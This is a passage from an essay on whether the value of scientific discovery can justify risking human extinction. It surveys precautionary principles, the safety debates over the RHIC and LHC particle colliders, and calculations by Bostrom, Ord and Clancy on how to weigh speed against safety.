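Knutzen doesn't claim to know how much weight this value has. He says it could be a real reason even if welfare almost always outweighed it, but he also says it is bounded. Welfare could in principle keep growing as long as there were more happy people, but people can't go on completing science forever. A defender of risky research therefore can't make the value large enough to justify the risk simply by imagining endless progress.

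In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that the problem of weight affects every view that humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people. His targets include Scheffler and Johann Frick, who holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake. He also discusses Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think extinction would wrong people in the past by making their sacrifices pointless.

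He imagines a future in which all lives are slightly too bad to be worth living, and assumes that extinction would be better. If all the lives were barely worth living, continuing would be better than extinction. If the lives in the first future are changed one at a time until it becomes the second, at some point continuing stops being worse than extinction. On a view that counts only welfare, this happens when the good lives balance the bad ones. Someone who gives survival extra value should put the point earlier, but it is hard to say how much earlier. The extra value is tiny if it can't make up for even one more bad life than good ones, but if it can make up for a million, we can ask why it couldn't make up for a million and one.

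A defender might say that some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as extinction, just as neither Einstein nor Bach seems the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that this rough equality must still end at some point, and that any choice of point looks arbitrary.

He admits that he hasn't shown the extra value to be unreal. The problem also isn't unique to humanity's survival. Nobody can say exactly how many headaches are as bad as a broken leg, but both are clearly bad. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he argues that many views may escape his objection if they give survival extra value only under certain conditions. Similarly, Knutzen could say that scientific progress adds value only when the people who make it have lives worth living.

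But not knowing how much discovery is worth weakens the case for taking risks to pursue it much more than it weakens the case for survival. People who want humanity to survive usually have many other reasons, so they hardly need to know how much discovery adds. Someone who wants to risk everyone's life for a discovery needs its value to outweigh those same reasons.

### Whose business is it?

Before publication, a reader of Knutzen's paper asked him whose business is unfinished. For much of history, only privileged people in a few cultures could take part in science, and they sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen replies that "humanity's business" is a convenient phrase for human projects of the right kind, and that a project needn't be universally shared for its loss to be bad. Masny also thinks worldwide agreement isn't necessary. Knutzen says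 that conflicts between projects raise a further question of justice, which he doesn't try to answer.

His reply is good enough for his own purpose. The loss of a language can be sad even if only a few thousand people ever spoke it, but that sadness alone doesn't oblige anyone to risk her life to preserve it. Unlike the runners in a relay, the farmer who never reads a physics paper hasn't joined a team. If someone promises her a share in the glory of a completed physics, she can say that she never asked for it.

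Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, rejects the idea of a grand human story or a higher purpose. He argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity goes extinct. But he thinks people can reasonably want successors who will remember them and think about their work, much as many want children. On this view, a physicist has a good reason to hope for younger physicists, but the reason is personal and doesn't entitle her to tell a farmer that humanity needs her theory.

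This may go too far. Governments tax people to pay for museums they never visit, and most of us accept that a society can ask its members to contribute to worthwhile things they don't care about. But a small tax is very different from a chance of death. Taxpayers can also vote against the government that taxes them, while people in other countries and people not yet born have no vote. So a collective purpose might justify asking the farmer for some money, and perhaps for a very small risk if she had a fair say in the decision. It doesn't give the people who care most about science the right to decide for her.

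### Risking the project to finish it

The philosophers who think humanity has unfinished business use that idea to explain why extinction would be bad. The more valuable the business is, the worse it would be for humanity to die out before finishing it. Anyone who values discovery as part of that business therefore has a strong reason not to risk human survival to pursue it.

People might accept a serious risk if a rival were about to beat them. Science as a shared human project has no rival, and the laws of nature will still be there to discover if research goes more slowly. If a risky technology wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to continue the work, unless intelligent machines could take it over.

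For someone who cares only about completing science, the condition is simple. Let *q* be the chance that humanity will eventually complete it without the dangerous technology. Let *r* be the chance with the technology, provided that it doesn't kill everyone, and let *p* be the chance that it does. The gamble helps only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* > *q*

If the technology would bring completion sooner without making it more likely, *r* equals *q* and no risk of extinction is worth taking. If it would raise the chance of completion from 80% to 90%, the break-even risk is about 11%.

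That figure is far too high as a guide to action, because it leaves out everyone who would die and everything else they value. It also comes from comparing the gamble with never building the technology. If waiting would reduce the danger to 1%, building it today would be better only if the danger were already below 1%.

Knutzen compares a long history with little discovery to a shorter one that reaches its full potential. A defender of risky technology could argue that if the short history might be better, perhaps a brilliant and dangerous future is better than a dull and safe one. But in Knutzen's example humanity reaches its potential before it ends, whereas a failed gamble would end humanity before it got there.

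### A civilization that would stand still

The self-defeat argument is weaker if people would make no more important discoveries without a dangerous technology, because they would then have no further progress to lose. In that case, *q* is zero, and even a 99% risk of extinction satisfies the condition above.

Hardly anyone would accept that gamble, and none of these philosophers' views requires it. The people in Knutzen's imagined future, where culture has gone as far as it can, still have friendship, art and the pleasure of thinking about physics. Scheffler's custodians would have just as much to look after, and the projects that Masny adds would continue. Knutzen holds that progress-value explains only part of why extinction is bad. A failed gamble would destroy all these other goods, while stagnation would deprive humanity only of the discoveries.

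The exception also requires the stagnation to be permanent. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but people living through a halt in science would find it very hard to know whether it was permanent. On Parfit's timescale, a halt of a thousand years would be a tiny interruption, and someone might find a safer method in that time, whereas nobody could try again after extinction. So the fear of stagnation is a good reason to look for other ways forward, but it is a reason to accept some extra risk only if there is strong evidence that no other way exists.

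### A civilization that would soon die anyway

Suppose instead that an asteroid will destroy the Earth in thirty years and that a dangerous machine might deflect it. The case for building the machine is powerful, but it is about survival and would be just as strong if nobody learned anything.

To test the value of discovery, suppose that nothing can stop the asteroid. Physicists propose an experiment that would reveal the basic laws of nature but has a 5% chance of destroying the world immediately. They would no longer be endangering centuries of later science, so the self-defeat argument fails. On Knutzen's view, completing the theory would still be a great achievement, even with only a few years left to enjoy it. Scheffler's doubts about physicists in a doomed world suggest that the physicists themselves might not see it that way.

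The other objections remain. Eight billion people still have up to thirty years to live, and a 5% chance of killing them all means 400 million expected deaths. A dying patient may volunteer for a dangerous experiment, but she can't consent for everyone else in the hospital. The experiment might be justified if everyone in the doomed world freely agreed to it, but without that agreement the physicists would be risking other people's last years for their own project.

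The argument for hurrying is more realistic if doom is less certain. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of extinction every century, and that science needs another ten centuries at its normal pace. Humanity would then have about a 35% chance of surviving to complete it. A technology that completed science in one century would raise this to 90% if the technology were safe. Someone who cared only about completing science could therefore accept up to a 61% chance that the technology would kill everyone.

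But it would make more sense to reduce the existing danger. Halving it to 5% per century would raise the chance of completing science at the normal pace from 35% to about 60%, without the gamble. It would also protect people who have no interest in physics.

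## The precautionary principle and the particle colliders, 1992 to 2010

Jonas's preference for the bad forecast was a forerunner of the precautionary principle, which countries began to write into international agreements in the 1980s. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective precautions.

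In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and asked for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

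Most versions of the precautionary principle combine uncertainty, harm and action, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. To apply one, people have to know how serious a harm it covers, how much evidence they need and what they must then do. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes one of the strongest versions, which a conference on Europe's seas adopted.

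| Version | Harm threshold | Evidence threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions, and make the proponent bear the burden of proof |
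| European Seas at Risk conference | A serious enough worst case | A small amount of doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle hardly conflicts with the discovery argument, because it requires only cost-effective measures. Discovery would need to override precaution only under a stronger version, in which a little doubt is enough to stop the work.

### Danger on every side

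Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He thinks they state a truism, but a useful one, because companies sometimes demand conclusive proof of harm before they will accept any regulation. He objects to strong versions, which require strict regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that they give no guidance because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. The more common complaint is that they are too cautious.

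One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Around 2001 the government was considering cutting the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the benefit ranged from five lives a year to more than a hundred, so a cautious regulator might choose the lower level. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems, and that people would then dig private wells containing even more arsenic. A strong precautionary principle therefore forbids both the old limit and the new one. Drug testing raises the same problem, because long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep patients from getting good ones.

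Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and danger comes from new technology.

The objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action is a weaker defense of pure research than of medicine. Patients die while they wait for a drug, but leaving a physics experiment switched off threatens nobody's health in any way we can foresee. We can imagine its results helping to deflect an asteroid one day, but we can as easily imagine them leading to a new weapon. Deflecting an asteroid would also be an instrumental benefit, not a benefit of understanding for its own sake. If the experiment is valuable because people would understand matter better, the principle can forbid running it without also forbidding the decision to leave it off.

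Max More, a philosopher who champions new technology, proposed a rival "proactionary" principle in 2004. It is based on people's freedom to experiment and innovate, which he considers vital to humanity. Under his principle, those who want to restrict a technology must justify the restriction, taking into account the opportunities it would close off, and keep it proportionate to the danger. More argues that people learn by trying things, so a rule that demands proof of safety first can prevent them from ever getting that proof. He thinks such a rule would have blocked most past discoveries.

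Learning by trial and error works well when people survive their errors. When early aviators crashed, others learned from the crashes and built better aeroplanes. But nobody learns from a trial that kills everyone. The burden of proof More proposes has the same fault as the one he attacks. If critics must prove an experiment dangerous before anyone restricts it, they may not be able to prove it decisively until the disaster happens.

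### When to plan for the worst

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious to use for every decision. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the gain is 99% likely.

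Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls to pick out the cases where maximin is reasonable:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Suppose physicists propose an experiment that might destroy the Earth, and nobody can say how likely this is. Let 0 stand for life as it is now.

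| | The feared process can't happen | The feared process can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment | 100 | −1,000,000 |
| Don't run it | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcome of running the experiment is −1,000,000 and the worst outcome of not running it is 0, so maximin favours not running it. Raising the value of the discovery from 100 to 100,000 would make no difference, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes. Ignoring the discovery's value is acceptable if nobody much minds missing the discovery, which is Gardiner's second condition. Anyone who thinks understanding has great final value will say that they do mind and that the condition fails.

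If "care relatively little" describes how people actually feel, maximin may not apply to such experiments, because physicists care enormously about them. But that doesn't show that the physicists should go ahead. They would need another rule, and the usual one, expected value, requires probabilities that nobody has.

Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could make up for them. On this reading, a discovery would defeat the condition only if it could make up for the death of everyone, including everyone who might have understood it, and I don't see how it could.

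The minimum that people secure by refusing the experiment includes friends, music, medicine and all the physics that existing instruments can teach them. They give up only the extra understanding, and perhaps only until someone finds a safer method. The discovery argument is therefore strongest against Gardiner's condition when the experiment is the only way to learn something very important. Even then, the people who bear the risk may care much less about learning it than the physicists do.

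Other philosophers have disputed whether Gardiner found the right principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his rule matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and offers several practices from navigation as a better match. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on avoiding risk, not on a dislike of unknown probabilities, and allows for rules that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. Such a rule would count the value of a discovery, but would require that value to be far greater than an expected-value calculation would.

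The condition that outcomes be realistic answers the worry, familiar from Jonas's rule, that people could use any frightening story to forbid anything. Hopster reports that Henry Shue calls a similar condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". One sign that a danger is realistic is that we can describe how it would happen, as we can for a reactor meltdown but not for a dropped pencil ending the world.

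In 2014, Daniel Steel answered Sunstein by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose a speculative danger is enough to ban nuclear power, but the coal plants that would replace it also pose a speculative danger. That version fails, and its users must demand stronger evidence of danger until it gives consistent advice. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

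Efficiency gives discovery a limited role in choosing precautions. If a permanent ban on an experiment and a two-year delay for outside checks would both make people safe enough, the delay is the better choice because less knowledge would be lost. If only the ban would make them safe enough, the lost knowledge would not justify choosing the delay. Someone still has to decide what counts as safe enough, and a defender of discovery can then argue for a looser standard.

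### Three ways to destroy the Earth

Particle colliders are the clearest test of these ideas, because almost everything their builders hoped to gain was knowledge. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, would smash gold nuclei together to recreate the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, would collide protons at much higher energies to look for new particles. Building colliders also produces better magnets and detectors, but engineers could develop those without running the collisions that people feared.

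In 1999, shortly before RHIC started, people asked whether it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that collisions might produce strangelets. He added that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but newspapers soon asked whether RHIC was safe. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

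Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first was that a collision could create a black hole, but they calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to make one.

The second was a collapse of empty space. Physicists think the vacuum can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Very cold water sometimes stays liquid until a knock makes it freeze. If our vacuum is in a similar condition, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of a more stable vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

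The third was the strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. Nuclei have a positive charge, so a positive strangelet would repel them and do no harm. A negative one would attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

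For RHIC to cause a strange-matter disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and the collider would have to be able to make small lumps of it that lasted long enough and had a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter, and theory suggested that it would have a positive charge and that colliding nuclei was a poor way to make it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a similar list by Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who concluded that if every condition held, "there just might be a problem".

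### The experiment nature has already run

The reviewers also had an argument that didn't require them to understand strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Some of these collisions are at least as violent as any in a collider. If such collisions could destroy planets, they should have done so already.

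We can turn this into a number. If nature has carried out *N* similar collisions without a disaster, the chance of disaster in each is probably not much more than 1 in *N*. So for an experiment with *n* collisions,

chance of disaster ≲ *n* ÷ *N*

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's total by theirs puts the chance of RHIC destroying the vacuum below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

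The argument is weaker for strangelets, because one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up as it passed through the rock. In a collider, beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out nearly at rest and survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in deep space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars. A dangerous one would then convert its star into strange matter, in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare.

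Even this argument has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to damage the Earth but decay before it reached a star. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), identified possible flaws of this kind, though he said they did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a further gap that nobody on the safety reviews had noticed. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets are destroyed, everyone who checks will see an intact one, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using the date the Earth formed. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them,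 but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the corrected risk at less than one chance in a trillion per year.

CERN commissioned its own reviews. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

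### Multiplying by six billion

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought his colleagues had misjudged how small such a risk must be to be acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he multiplied the published limits on the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's ten-year life by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Limit × 6 billion people |
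|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 deaths |
| Rate of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 deaths |
| Survival of the Moon, less favourable assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 deaths |
| Survival of the Moon, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 deaths |

Dar and colleagues called their limit from supernovae "safe and stringent" and said it meant RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But the limit allowed a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster per decade, or roughly one expected disaster in 500 million years, so it was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. In the first draft of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They removed such remarks after Kent complained, and said they would not try to decide what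 risk was acceptable.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova limit, told New Scientist that it was absurd to multiply the limit by the global population. In his defense, each person faced little danger. Two in 100 million is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and many people would accept that risk for physics, or for much less. But regulators do add up tiny risks when they fall on many people. A pollutant that gave everyone on Earth the same small chance of death would kill about 120 people, and its manufacturer could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that each person's risk had been small.

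Kent argued that a chance of killing everyone is, if anything, worse than the certain death of the same expected number of people, because reasonable people are averse to large losses. Extinction would also mean the loss of all later generations. He compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed for a chance below one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill a few people. To be equally strict about an accident that would kill six billion, regulators would have to keep its chance below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If the lives of future generations count equally, the figure falls to about 10⁻²².

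Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on the number of people RHIC would kill on average, based on the largest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. The real risk could be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He showed that this evidence was not reassuring enough by itself, although physicists had said that it was.

The same multiplication shows why the LHC reviewers had to count cosmic-ray collisions with other stars. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. Those collisions alone would limit the chance of disaster to about 1 in 100,000, or 65,000 expected deaths. Adding collisions with the Sun reduces the limit to about seven expected deaths. It becomes negligible only with the vast number of collisions elsewhere, and relying on those requires further assumptions about whether stars would stop whatever the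 collisions produced.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent rejected this because an unavoidable danger doesn't entitle anyone to add another. The fact that everyone dies eventually would not justify an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

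### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A safety review can give the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, worked out what follows. The total risk has two parts:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

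Suppose a review finds a risk of 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

total risk = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

That is about 1 in 10 million, or a hundred times the risk stated in the review. With the world population of 6.5 billion when the paper was written, expected deaths rise from about 7 to about 650. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so the total would hardly change even if the reviewers refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion.

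*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke in a talk at Oxford of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The total risk also depends on the chance that the argument behind this figure is wrong, and no human argument is reliable enough to justify a total that low.

The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

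"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into three kinds. A calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a spacecraft near Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked lithium-7's contribution to the yield. The underlying theory can also be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactivity warms it from inside, and his estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

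The hardest number to choose is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. A flawed safety argument leaves people roughly where they were before they heard it and adds no evidence of danger. The strangelet scenario was unlikely from the start, and Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that gaps in the cosmic-ray evidence wouldn't make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 10,000, the total in the example falls back to about 1 in a billion.

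Ord and colleagues replied that nobody had given an argument for a figure that low. They supposed, for illustration, that people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. That may well have been true, but they thought CERN needed to explain why, and that the existing review should not be the final word. Their criticism is fair even if the LHC was safe, because the reviewers had not estimated the part of the risk that mattered most.

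Several independent arguments can also lower the total. Steven Giddings and Mangano offered such arguments about black holes. They first argued that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed such evaporation, so they also considered black holes that didn't evaporate. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and one that didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose its charge. In case it could, they calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. Either it would take billions of years to harm the Earth, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

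If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. In practice, arguments are never fully independent. A surprise in basic physics, or a mistake repeated by the same physicists, could undermine several at once. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently. To reduce unconscious bias, they also suggest that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second team tries to show that there is a danger. The two teams would then criticize each other's work and revise it.

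Defenders of this reasoning say it doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, they argue, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because people can describe how it might cause a disaster, and no similar story makes leaving it off equally dangerous. The objection that the reasoning forbids too much is also weaker where the estimated risks are larger, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues about AI.

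### Why the colliders ran

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. Physicists got much of the knowledge they had hoped for: they learned at RHIC that the matter of the early universe flowed like an almost perfect liquid, and in 2012 they found the Higgs boson at the LHC. The Earth survived, but its survival is very little evidence about whether the risk was acceptable. Nobody would have been left to record a disaster, and a gamble with a 1 in 10 million chance of one would almost certainly have ended well too.

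The officials who approved the colliders had heard from their experts that there was no danger, so their approval doesn't show that society accepts a small risk of extinction for the sake of knowledge. Neither safety review argued that understanding the early universe was worth a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone.

The officials accepted the chance that their experts were wrong, whether or not they thought about it. So did most of the public, who knew about the fears and largely ignored them. This suggests that people don't apply the strongest precautionary principles to dangers that seem fanciful, but it doesn't show how they would treat a danger they believed in.

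Kent suggested a better way to find out what people think the knowledge is worth. He imagined that RHIC was known to kill a fixed number of bystanders, perhaps through radiation, and considered how many deaths people would accept. He was sure that politicians would not have approved it if it would kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit below ten. In expected deaths, killing ten people is equivalent to a 1 in 600 million chance of killing all six billion. This is one of the few figures anyone has offered for the risk that a great discovery might justify, but it is one physicist's guess about other people's opinions and leaves out future generations.

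Kent's question is about people who gain little from the experiment and never agreed to it, so the low figure of ten lives may reflect their right not to be harmed more than a low opinion of physics. Governments arguably give up far more lives than that for knowledge already, since the several billion dollars they spent on the LHC could have saved many thousands of people from malaria. But failing to save someone is different from killing a bystander, as Ross thought. A technician also died in the tunnel in 2005 when heavy equipment fell on him, and construction continued, but he had taken a job with known dangers.

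Kent accepts that advancing basic science is a real benefit, and that the benefits might justify a non-negligible risk. He points out that RHIC's defenders hadn't made this case. That case would have been hard to quantify. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, reviews ways to measure the value of research, such as jobs, patents, publications and expert opinion, and concludes that none is both quantitative and comprehensive. He thinks such measurements can inform a debate but shouldn't decide it.

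Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable limit on risk well before an experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in the experiment. He thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk before it ran at full power. He accepted that stricter limits might delay some interesting experiments or rule them out.

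## Does faster progress repay the risk it brings? Calculations from 2003 to 2024

Kent didn't calculate what would be lost by delaying an experiment, but several philosophers and economists have since tried to do this for technology in general. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already estimated what would be lost by waiting to settle other star systems. He took the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

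Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor hurrying as much as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so for someone who wants the largest expected number of good lives, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

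His conclusion requires a large part of what matters to add up across people and times, though happiness need not be the only good. On a person-affecting view, the balance between speed and safety is much closer. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life, on average, for each person alive at the time. If new technology could let some of those people live far longer, they would have a strong reason to want it soon. Bostrom developed this idea into a full model in 2026.

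### A thousand years of inquiry

Bostrom's reasoning also applies to knowledge. Suppose a new instrument would make possible 1,000 years of valuable inquiry but has a 5% chance of killing everyone when physicists switch it on. Ten years of safety work would cut the chance to 4%. The table shows the expected years of inquiry.

| | Counting all 1,000 years | Counting only the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
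| Build now | 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |
| Wait ten years | 0.96 × 990 = 950.4 | 0.96 × 40 = 38.4 |

The break-even point is 960 years. Over 1,000 years, waiting is very slightly better, and over a billion years it is better by almost ten million expected years. But for someone who cares only about knowledge and counts only the next 50 years, building now is better. The table does not count the people the instrument might kill.

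The example assumes that inquiry must end on a fixed date, so ten years of waiting means ten fewer years of discovery. If waiting only postponed the full 1,000 years, it would yield 960 expected years.

It also assumes that every year of inquiry is equally valuable. A ten-year delay pushes everything back, so the years lost are the last ten. The loss is smaller than the one shown in the table if the great discoveries come early and the last decade only adds details, and larger if knowledge keeps getting deeper.

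The least realistic assumption is that people learn nothing of value while they wait, since existing telescopes and laboratories would still be running. If the ten years of waiting were as valuable as any others, waiting would yield 960.4 expected years on the long view and 48.4 on the short view, both better than building now. Even for someone who counts only 50 years, building now is better only if a year with existing instruments is worth less than 91% of a year with the new one.

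### When progress brings the end closer

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who criticized the collider safety reviews, questions the assumption of a fixed end date. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, morals and institutions all a year ahead of where they would have been.

To illustrate his result, suppose that humanity has five periods left and that life gets steadily better, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total is 15. Now suppose that all progress comes one period earlier. If humanity still ends on the same date, the values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. But if progress also brings the end one period closer, the values are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14, because people reach the better periods sooner but lose the first one and gain no extra period at the end.

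The date of humanity's end would be fixed if the cause were an asteroid or the Sun burning out. Progress could bring the end closer if the cause were a war with some future weapon, or if people used up their resources too early. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that historians can show that progress has made life better without showing that it would be good to speed it up, because they don't consider whether progress also shortens the future. His result also allows that progress could be better than standing still, even if it eventually destroys humanity.

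In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, and he allows that value to include knowledge and achievements as well as wellbeing. The result of the five-period example depends on whether the value lies in understanding or in discovery. If understanding is good for every year that people have it, as health is, the example works the same way and the total can fall. If the value lies only in the event of discovery, the total stays the same when the end moves closer, because people make the same discoveries earlier. In that case, speeding up all progress helps only if the end date doesn't move.

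Ord is more open to differential progress, which means speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. Moral and institutional progress seem less likely than new weapons to bring about an early end to humanity. But he warns that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the other parts is probably even worse. Differential progress might therefore mean delaying some science and technology.

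For someone who loves knowledge, slowing only the dangerous research is more attractive than slowing all of it, since astronomers could carry on while virologists waited for better safeguards. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort research in this way. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs", and he expected any separation to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be very valuable. For example, if a vaccine is ready five years before a terrorist can make the virus, it hardly matters that the two technologies couldn't have been kept apart forever.

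### A year of science against a year of danger

Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is good on balance. He compared the normal course of science with a world in which science stops for one year.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in all later years and accounts for about 56% of the yearly gain in life expectancy. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach an average person.

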